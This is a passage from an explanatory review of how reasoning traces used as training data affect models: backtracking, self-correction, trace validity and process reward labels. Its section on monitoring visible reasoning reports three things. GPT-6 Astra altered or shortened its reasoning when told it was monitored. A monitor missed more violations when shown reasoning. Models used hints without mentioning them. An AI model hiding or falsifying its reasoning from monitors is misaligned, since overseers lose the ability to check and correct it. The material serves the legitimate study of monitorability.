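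Qin and colleagues found two reasons why the search-trained model did worse than the direct-path model on Countdown. First, it had copied the program's inefficient search and met roughly as many dead ends on each problem as the program did, while the direct-path model solved most of its problems in fewer than ten attempts. Second, the search records were needlessly detailed. Leaving out one step of each search in the training data brought the search-trained model to about the same level as the direct-path model.

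They attribute the reversal on Sudoku to the depth of the search. A simplified puzzle might need d guesses, each right half the time, with every wrong guess showing up at once. Starting over after each wrong guess would take 2^d attempts on average, which is 16 for d = 4 and about a million for d = 20. Redoing only the wrong guess would take about 2d guesses, which is 8 for d = 4 and 40 for d = 20. Wrong guesses in a real Sudoku often show up late, so backtracking saves less work.

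Sampling many solutions also requires a way to recognise the right one, which is easy for these puzzles but not for a proof. The models had at most 144 million parameters and were trained on only one game, so the results may not apply to mathematics.

After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the search-trained model solved nearly 70% of the problems, more than the 57% solved by the program it had learned from. The direct-path model improved to just over 40% on a single attempt, but its solutions became less varied, so sampling more of them helped much less. The theoretical results in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) agree with the large gains for models that can backtrack. Imitating a search thus seems to give a model a poor strategy that it can later improve through reinforcement learning.

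### Giving reinforcement learning something to work with

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, started from a puzzling difference between two models with 3 billion parameters. After the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, Qwen2.5 solved about 60% of the problems and Llama 3.2 about 30%. Before training, Qwen already showed more of four behaviours:

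- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- backtracking
- subgoal setting, or dividing the problem into smaller parts
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what appears in successful attempts, so the team suspected that Llama's attempts contained too little to strengthen. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces with chosen behaviours and briefly fine-tuned both Llama and Qwen on them before reinforcement learning. With traces that included backtracking, Llama caught up with Qwen or passed it. Traces that were empty, or filled with placeholder tokens to the same length, left Llama at about 30 to 35%, so extra length alone did not help. Traces with all four behaviours but only wrong answers worked as well as traces with correct answers.

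This last result is weak evidence for the conclusion, sometimes drawn from it, that correctness is unimportant. A Countdown trace can miss the target even when all its arithmetic is correct. Such a trace is a series of sensible but unsuccessful attempts, so the experiment provides little evidence about false steps.

The team also addressed the shortage of backtracking and verification in ordinary text. Both are rare even in web pages about mathematics, perhaps because, as Ye and colleagues point out, people who notice an error in an article delete it. A Qwen model rewrote mathematical web pages as questions, thoughts and answers to produce two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one with the four behaviours and one with very little of them. After further pretraining on the first set, Llama again matched Qwen in reinforcement learning, while the second set brought limited improvement.

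#### How many dead ends?

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of dead ends in the traces used before reinforcement learning. Besides Countdown and Sudoku, they used Arc 1D, which asks for the rule that turns one row of coloured cells into another. The table gives each model's accuracy after training with different numbers of dead ends per trace:

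| Puzzle | Model | No dead ends | 1 | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Arc 1D | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Arc 1D | Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
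| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
| Sudoku | Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

The best number of dead ends in a training trace was zero for Arc 1D, one for Countdown and five or more for Sudoku, and Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems call for more backtracking. The overall pattern is convincing because three models agree on it, but the exact numbers are not. The smallest Qwen model scored zero on Sudoku when trained on traces with one dead end and when trained on traces with ten, which suggests that training sometimes failed outright.

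The amount of backtracking in the training traces also differs from the amount the model ends up using. On Countdown, the model first trained on traces with one dead end each wrote about 800 tokens per problem after reinforcement learning, while the one first trained on traces with none wrote about 110. One dead end per trace was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to develop a long search.

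Cai and colleagues also ran a first test on MATH. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 20.8% when it started from the dataset's own solutions and 25.7% when it started from versions with one error inserted and corrected. However, a larger Qwen model wrote the versions with errors, and rewording alone improved results in several of the comparisons between human and model traces, so the gain may not come from the errors at all. Du and colleagues found no gain from inserting errors into model-written solutions.

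### Do models learn to correct their answers?

Published traces from reasoning models are full of apparent self-checks, but few of these change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every point at which eight reasoning models stated a possible answer to a math problem, and compared each answer with the next. In more than 90% of these comparisons, the model repeated its answer or restated a correct one in an equivalent form. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes similar reflections in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which only affirm earlier reasoning.

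These figures understate the value of backtracking, because Kang and colleagues count only what follows a complete answer. If a model catches, before writing 13, that k = 0 gives a one-digit number, they do not count the correction. They also do not count revisions that are never written out. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a model that reasons in its internal states instead of in text. The model switched from one settled answer to another on 32% of multiple-choice questions, and 52% of the switches led to the right answer.

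Kang and colleagues also trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on traces cut off at points ranging from the first statement of an answer to the sixth, with the total number of tokens held constant. Models trained on traces with six statements scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that extra reflection shows the model several routes to the same result. But they had selected traces in which the correct answer appears more than six times, so the data probably mostly repeated correct answers and rarely corrected wrong ones.

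#### Why imitating corrections transfers poorly

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained directly on corrections. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered MATH problems, read a note that there might be an error, and answered again. The team then fine-tuned the model on selected pairs of answers:

| Pairs used for training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
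|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers matched with separate right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

For every wrong answer the untrained model corrected, it changed more than three right answers to wrong ones. At best, fine-tuning taught it to leave right answers alone, but it corrected hardly any more wrong ones than before. The fine-tuned model in the last row made no corrections at all.

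Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is that the easiest way to fit such data is to give a good first answer and then repeat it with few changes. The other is a mismatch between the errors in the data and the errors the model makes after training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers it had produced before training, but worse at correcting its new ones. Errors by people or by another model are likely to be an even worse match than the model's own earlier errors.

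The proposed remedy, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on fresh attempts by the model. In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second answer while keeping its first answers close to those of the original model. This prevents it from putting all the improvement into the first answer. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus for progress from one to the other. On MATH, the original model scored 11.2 points lower on its second answers than on its first. After SCoRe, it scored 4.4 points higher on its second answers, a 15.6-point improvement in the change between answers.

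One compromise is to take the errors from the model and the corrections from another source. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) does this for Countdown by inserting steps of a known solution into the model's failed searches. The combined trace remains likely under the model but continues correctly from a point where the model went wrong.

#### Repairing single steps

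*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) moves the correction from the whole answer to the step. Let h stand for a problem, some correct steps and one wrong step. The training data contain two continuations: c flags the error and repairs it, while w carries on as if nothing had happened. With P_ref for a frozen copy of the model, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(c \mid h)}{P_{\text{ref}}(c \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(w \mid h)}{P_{\text{ref}}(w \mid h)}\right)$$

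where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as c becomes more probable relative to w. Because the wrong step is part of h, this loss does not train the model to write it, just as with masking.

Seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters first learned to prefer correct steps, then trained on 8,416 of these pairs. The full procedure raised their average accuracy on four benchmarks by 0.5 to 5.2 points. Part of that gain came from the preference training on correct steps, and adding self-correction raised accuracy by a further 0.1 to 2.3 points. The gains were smaller for recent models, which already corrected themselves more often. All seven models trained on wrong steps from the same existing dataset, so the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues describe may have limited the gains.

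### When checking becomes overthinking

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy, which researchers call overthinking. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analyse a very simple case mathematically. A one-layer network learns from short records of gradient descent, an algorithm that estimates the weights in a linear formula by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the formula's error on a set of examples. The network then has to continue the algorithm for more steps than any record contains.

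If it has learned the procedure exactly, it can go on indefinitely. If it has learned it imperfectly, two things can go wrong. Errors may accumulate, so that each step adds an error that later steps don't remove and the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. Or errors may amplify, so that each step magnifies the existing ones and the squared error grows exponentially. With α for the number of examples per unknown weight, τ for the number of training problems per unknown weight and K for the number of steps in each record, the network learns the procedure exactly when

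$$\tau (K-1) > \max\left(1, \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

For α = 0.5, the left side must exceed 2. When examples are this scarce, adding training traces can at first make long reasoning worse, though enough of them make it stable.

The records in this model contain no errors, which weakens the argument that flawless traces cannot teach recovery. Each step of gradient descent compares the current estimate with the examples again, so earlier errors shrink wherever the examples determine the answer. A person who substitutes a result back into the original equation benefits in the same way. Some flawless traces may teach recovery if their steps keep referring to the problem, not only to the previous step. But the network only does linear regression, and it is unknown whether language models behave similarly.

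Developers can discourage empty checking without discouraging correction. In reinforcement learning, *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward for correct answers, equal to the share of the trace that comes after the first correct answer. If a 6,000-token trace reaches the right answer at token 4,000, the penalty is one third. Correcting an earlier wrong answer is not penalized. Combined with fine-tuning on traces without a closing summary, this penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 28% and lowered its average accuracy from 69.9% to 68.7%. Qwen3-32B's responses became 40% shorter, and its accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, because a model that cannot reliably distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones will also check the wrong ones less.

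### What to include in training data

Abandoned approaches are worth including for problems that require a search, particularly a deep one in which the writer can recognise a dead end and return to a definite earlier point. For problems with a direct route, they only add length. A few per trace are probably enough if reinforcement learning follows. Without it, the model may be limited to the search method it copied. People thinking aloud could supply more sensible dead ends than a program that tries moves in a fixed order, but none of these experiments compared the two.

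Repaired errors need more care. They should be errors the model tends to make, and the repair should come directly after each one. They should also vary, so that no single error becomes the most probable continuation, and the data should include plenty of correct work that the model leaves unchanged. Where a developer can locate the wrong steps, masking them has little downside and helps prevent the model from copying them. Human mistakes are a doubtful source because a model trained on them would practise repairing errors it may seldom make. For a pretrained model, fine-tuning on corrections is at most a preparatory step, since the clearest improvement in correcting whole answers came from reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh mistakes.

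## Does a trace have to be valid or readable to be a good training target?

Many training traces contain errors that no later step corrects. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data with Algorithmic Chains of Thought*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) used programs to write traces for calculations and inserted two kinds of errors. They added some after the program had finished, so later steps still used the right value. They introduced others during the calculation, so later steps used the wrong value. Fine-tuned models tolerated high rates of the first kind but did much worse with the second, even at lower rates.

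In the remainder problem, writing "k runs from 1 to 21" but still counting 12 values would be an isolated slip. Starting k at 0 and therefore counting 13 values would be an inherited error. One likely reason for the difference is that the text around a slip contradicts it, and the next step usually contains the right value. After an inherited error, the rest of the trace is consistent with the mistake, so it gives the model no sign of the error.

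This fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell steadily as they trained a model on more and more invented formulas. It is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's finding that training on QwQ traces with wrong final answers worked as well as training on traces with correct ones.

### Does it help to remove wrong traces?

*Hint Tuning* reports that removing traces with wrong answers can lower accuracy. The method trains a reasoning model on its own traces, which are shortened for easier problems. Trained on all 1,000 traces, the model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025. Trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers, it scored 43.3% and 33.3%. The team thinks the scores fell because the filter mostly removed long, exploratory traces on hard problems, which teach a model to break a problem down and check its work.

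The two sets differ in size, length and difficulty as well as correctness. Size may matter least, since a 7-billion-parameter model scored between 46.7% and 52.5% on AIME 2024 whether it trained on 200 examples or 2,000. Noise is a bigger concern, because each contest has only 30 problems. The scores for the two sets are all whole numbers of problems (15 against 13 on AIME, 16 against 10 on HMMT), which suggests the model attempted each problem once.

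The model in this comparison is unnamed, but its scores before training closely match those of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In the main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, that model scored 59.4% on AIME 2025 and only 32.7% on HMMT with the same method. If the models are the same, the 20-point advantage on HMMT may be mostly luck. Both training sets also left the model well below its original 73.3% on AIME 2025. The experiment gives little reason to think wrong traces are better than correct ones, but also little reason to discard the wrong ones.

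Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, changed only whether the traces were correct, keeping the number of traces and the final answers the same. They used questions about short passages. One question was where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was working for Haigazian University. A correct trace names the type of question and quotes the fact that answers it, which here is that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the wrong traces, a program picked the wrong type and an irrelevant fact but kept the right answer.

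| Dataset | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

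The students also learned to write the wrong traces. One Llama model cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959 in its trace, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces do not reliably improve answers. That is true of these tasks, although correct traces still beat wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons. More importantly, training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five of the seven. The student models could mostly find the answer in the passage without writing a trace first, so the trace's content made little difference. The team also ran a statistical test that found no relation between correct traces and correct answers, but only for models trained on wrong traces, where a relation was unlikely anyway.

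### When a program can check every step

A better test needs problems where the trace helps the model reach the answer and a program can check the trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of program-generated grade-school problems as Ye and colleagues. Because a program generates the problems, the quantities needed at each step are known. A trace counts as valid if it defines every name before using it, uses the right inputs at each step, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the requested quantity.

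The team trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. Some models trained on valid traces, others on traces from unrelated problems, and others on traces in which the team had shuffled the tokens of the first sentences. All answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

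| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 75% scrambled | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
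| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

None of the models trained on scrambled or unrelated traces wrote a valid trace. The model trained on unrelated traces solved 82% of the problems while writing about different ones, but the model that wrote no trace solved 88%, so the unrelated traces did not help. Most of those problems are short enough to solve without written steps.

With 30% of the sentences in the traces scrambled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as without a trace, even though part of every trace it wrote was unreadable. The scrambled part comes first, where steps are often simple, so the model may have done them internally and used the intact steps for the rest. As the scrambled part grew, accuracy collapsed, starting with the longest problems.

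#### Valid training traces do not guarantee valid output

The model trained only on valid traces also wrote invalid ones, mainly on problems longer than any it had trained on. Among its correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20 and 31.6% on those with 23.

The last figure stands for 750 traces. Of these, 352 broke the format so badly that the checking program could not read them. Another 384 had no arithmetic errors and would have looked fine to someone who read only the trace, but they did not match the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity.

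Some of these errors are harmless. In the paper's example, two quantities both equal 21, so a step that uses the wrong one still gets the right result. Other right answers must have been lucky. On 2,470 of the 4,096 hardest problems, the model's trace was invalid, its answer was wrong, or both. Answering 0 every time would get about 370 of those problems right, so perhaps half of the 750 right answers with invalid traces were lucky.

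The training traces also determined features that look like signs of planning. Ye and colleagues found that their models computed only the quantities a question needed, and took this as evidence that the models plan ahead. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that compute every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, only 40% of its traces computed just the necessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal traces. Leaving out unnecessary quantities may therefore reflect the training traces rather than planning.

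### Useful traces and valid traces

These experiments make more sense with a distinction that Puduppully and colleagues draw. A trace is useful if it helps the model compute the answer, and valid if its steps form a sound argument for that answer. With a* for the right answer, one way to express usefulness is

$$U(c) = \log P_\theta(a^* \mid x, c) - \log P_\theta(a^* \mid x)$$

which is positive if trace c makes the right answer more probable. Usefulness depends on the model, since θ appears in both terms. Validity depends only on the problem and the text.

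Neither SFT nor RLVR measures whether a trace is valid. If a model wrongly lets k run from 0 to 12 in the remainder problem but still counts twelve values, its invalid trace may still be useful. The bare statement "it is 12" is also useful, though it isn't an argument. But a sound proof may be useless to a model that can't follow it.

A good training target has to help the student solve new problems as well as support the answer attached to it, and validity seems to matter for this. On the grade-school problems, training on mostly meaningless traces gave acceptable accuracy on short problems but failed on longer ones. Traces with a small damaged part worked as well as intact ones at every problem length. These results suggest that most of a trace, but not all of it, has to be sound for the student to learn something general.

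Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which includes several members of both research teams, has made a stronger claim. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on mazes, using records of A* search, a standard path-finding algorithm, as traces. According to Bhambri and colleagues, correct answers and valid traces were only loosely related, and accuracy held up when the team swapped traces between problems. Trace length was also unrelated to how much computation the maze required. These results held after reinforcement learning. In a position paper, the group argues that researchers should stop calling such tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" traces.

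The best evidence against a broad reading of the maze result comes from the same group's later work. Kambhampati also co-wrote *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, in which swapped traces did worse than no traces. Puduppully and colleagues write that the meaning of a trace seems to matter for generalisation, and that their conclusions are narrower than "chain-of-thought does not matter". Li, Cao and colleagues' work also supports this, since their student's accuracy collapsed when every digit was random. An invalid trace also doesn't prove that the model reasoned badly, because the model may have done the right computation internally and written down something else.

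### Does later reinforcement learning repair the damage?

Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), and errors in the SFT data matter less if RL corrects them. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) tested whether it does, using OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, and GSM8K's human-written solutions.

They first collected 601 wrong traces from a trial run and sorted the errors into six types, such as using the wrong operator or forgetting a step. A program then inserted one such error into a human solution and recalculated everything after it, so these were the inherited errors that Havrilla and Iyer had found harmful. They varied the type of error, whether it came in the first or last equation, the share of damaged solutions, and whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong. This gave 360 damaged training sets,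 plus one undamaged set. After SFT on each set, they ran GRPO with the original problems and measured pass@2.

| SFT data | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Human solutions, undamaged | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Human solutions, all damaged (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight one-line sums, all wrong | – | 69.3% |

After SFT alone, accuracy fell sharply for models trained on the damaged sets, to almost zero in the worst case. Bad reasoning doesn't explain the whole drop, because two-thirds of the damaged sets also trained the model on wrong final answers. But after GRPO, no model trained on a damaged set scored more than 1.83 points below the one trained on the undamaged set.

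The strangest result is in the last row, where the training examples are wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, in the same format as the real solutions. Training on eight of these sums prepared the model for reinforcement learning better than training on thousands of correct human solutions. The exact figure is unreliable, since eight correct sums gave only 60.9%, and it is hard to see why wrong sums should be better. But the team tried twelve sets of correct or wrong sums, and nearly all of them beat every one of the 361 sets based on GSM8K.

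Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the form of a trace and that the reasoning comes from reinforcement learning. Alternatively, training on thousands of human solutions may push the model towards GSM8K's terse style, while training on eight sums teaches it the format without otherwise changing how it writes. This would fit the evidence that training on unfamiliar human text can damage skills a model already has.

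The model could solve 22% of GSM8K problems in one attempt before any training, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward. If the model almost never solved the problems, damage before reinforcement learning might last. GRPO rewarded only correct answers, so the recovery in accuracy does not show that the final traces were valid.

### Who can follow the traces?

A trace can be readable or valid without being both. Readability makes little difference in training the student model, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to check a model's reasoning.

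Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate traces for the CoTemp QA questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Each participant saw five examples of one kind: full DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or the short correct traces from the researchers' training experiment. GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries and explanations.

| Kind of trace | "Helped me understand why the model concluded what it did" | Mental demand |
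|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 traces | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Short correct traces | 4.86 | 2.31 |

Training on the R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, and training on the short correct ones gave the lowest. So the traces people found hardest to read were usually the best training data. But a two-line trace about one sentence in a passage will be easier to read than R1's long deliberation, so the ratings mostly measure length. We can learn little from them about traces for hard problems, where no two-line version exists.

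#### Can weaker models follow stronger ones?

Developers increasingly use models to check other models, and cheap monitors are often weaker than the models they check. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave a weaker model, with 1 or 3.8 billion parameters, progressively longer beginnings of a correct trace. The weaker model finished the problem from each beginning, and they averaged its accuracy. A high average means the trace contains steps a weaker model can use.

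| Model that wrote the traces | Its own accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 10 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

The evidence for a general trade-off between a model's accuracy and the helpfulness of its traces is weak. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 and conclude that more accurate models write less helpful traces. GPT-OSS-120B fits that conclusion, but Kimi-K2 ranks third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and DeepSeek-R1 ranks fourth for accuracy and third for helpfulness. Across all 12 models, the published ranks give a correlation of only about −0.17. Trace length is a better predictor of helpfulness (0.68), which is plausible because a long trace is less likely to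 skip steps that a weaker model needs.

When a weak model judged whether mathematics traces were correct, its alarms were more often justified for models whose traces were more helpful by this measure. The correlation was 0.90 for errors that the team had inserted and 0.87 for natural ones. For GPT-OSS-120B's traces, the monitor's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect monitor, was 0.83 on inserted errors but only 0.47 on natural ones. For Kimi-K2's, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80. On the science questions, the relation disappeared once the team accounted for length, probably because a small model lacks the knowledge to check the facts.

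The team did not test human readers, and traces that suit a small model may not suit a person. R1's traces were among the most helpful to weaker models, but people found them tiring. Standard reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, barely rewarded helpfulness to weaker models, so training with them probably wouldn't encourage it.

### Monitoring visible reasoning

Readable traces also matter for safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that visible reasoning gives people a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, but that this chance may be fragile. They ask developers to consider how development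 decisions affect it, and the choice of training traces is one such decision.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. It also raises the concern that changes in training procedures or data could remove this advantage.

One warning sign is controllability, a model's ability to change its visible reasoning on request. A model that can do this might also hide its reasoning from a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI still considered the low controllability of leading models to be good news. It also found that controllability fell with more post-training and longer reasoning. Later models changed the picture. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives results from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

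| Model | Followed instructions to modify its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that somebody was monitoring its reasoning. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls, with no visible reasoning. Astra also did better than its predecessor on several broader safety tests, so a model can behave better on average while becoming harder to check.

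OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can each increase controllability. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models get more intelligent.

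The UK institute reached a similar conclusion from tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that tracking what AI systems do is increasingly important because developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended.

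Seeing a model's reasoning as well as its actions can make a monitor miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a British test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a simulation. It missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. The monitor may have accepted a plausible justification in the trace, or the two related models may share blind spots. Exame also mentions other tests in which the reasoning helped monitors find problems they had missed when they saw only the actions.

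A trace can be valid and readable but still leave out what decided the answer. Exame describes experiments in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Zaman and Srivastava have replied that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures. Even so, a monitor that has to detect the hint cannot rely on the trace to mention it.

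### Does human-written or human-edited data keep traces readable?

The best-known attempt to make traces readable through human editing is DeepSeek's cold-start set for R1, which was based on R1-Zero's mixed-language traces. Some of the edited style remained after two rounds of reinforcement learning, since R1 still writes in the first person more often than R1-Zero did. But DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for staying in one language, so the editing doesn't account for all of the improvement. Even after the editing and the language reward, readers in Bhambri and colleagues' study gave R1's traces the lowest ratings. Without ratings of R1-Zero's traces, we can't tell how much the editing helped.

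Readable training data may not be enough either. R1's traces ranked third for helping weaker models, but those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by imitating R1, ranked tenth. The distilled model's traces were also much shorter than R1's, which may explain their lower rank.

Training on human-written solutions could stop a model from showing its reasoning if the solutions are in the wrong format. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. The target responses contained an explanation and an answer but no separate trace. The models often kept giving good answers but quickly stopped writing complete traces. Leaving the missing trace out of the loss, so that training did not reward the models for skipping it, prevented much of this decline. A textbook solution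 used as the response would have the same format, so it might have the same effect however clear it is.

OpenAI's finding that model-generated data can increase controllability comes closest to a reason for preferring human data, but it does not come from a comparison with human-written reasoning. A model with low controllability can also still write traces that nobody can follow. None of these studies trains copies of the same model on human-written, human-edited and unedited traces and then has people look for errors in each copy's reasoning. They therefore leave open whether human data keeps reasoning readable, and whether any benefit would last through reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer.

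## What do step-level labelling standards count as correct reasoning?

A program can check every step in the solution to a generated grade-school problem, but a person or a model has to judge the steps of an ordinary prose solution. Researchers write labelling standards that define a good step for these judgments. They mostly use the labels to train process reward models (PRMs), which then score unlabelled steps. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several attempts, reward single steps in reinforcement learning, or choose traces for a training set.

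Scores from a process reward model (PRM) can help select correct answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) tested reward models by having each choose from 100 attempts at each recent exam question. The PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

A PRM learns to give high scores to the kinds of steps that are labelled correct. Labelling standards differ on how to treat dead ends and steps that skip over a lot of reasoning, and they differ most on mistakes that the trace later corrects.

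### The first major mistake

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators a GSM8K problem, its human-written solution and a model's attempt, and asked them to find the first "major mistake". A major mistake is a step that states something incorrect or that has to be undone to reach the correct solution. Every step before the first major mistake gets the label "correct", and that step and all later ones get "incorrect". The team collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 attempts.

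These labels describe the trace up to a given step, not the step alone. In the five-step remainder trace, step 5 gives the right total but is labelled "incorrect" because an earlier step is false. This distinction mattered little in 2022, when models rarely recovered from an error.

The second half of the definition is harder to apply to a dead end, such as trying convex hulls on the rotating-line problem. It is unclear whether dropping the attempt counts as undoing a step, though this rarely comes up in grade-school problems.

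### PRM800K: positive, neutral and negative

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems, from the MATH dataset. Their PRM800K dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions. The labellers knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards a particular method.

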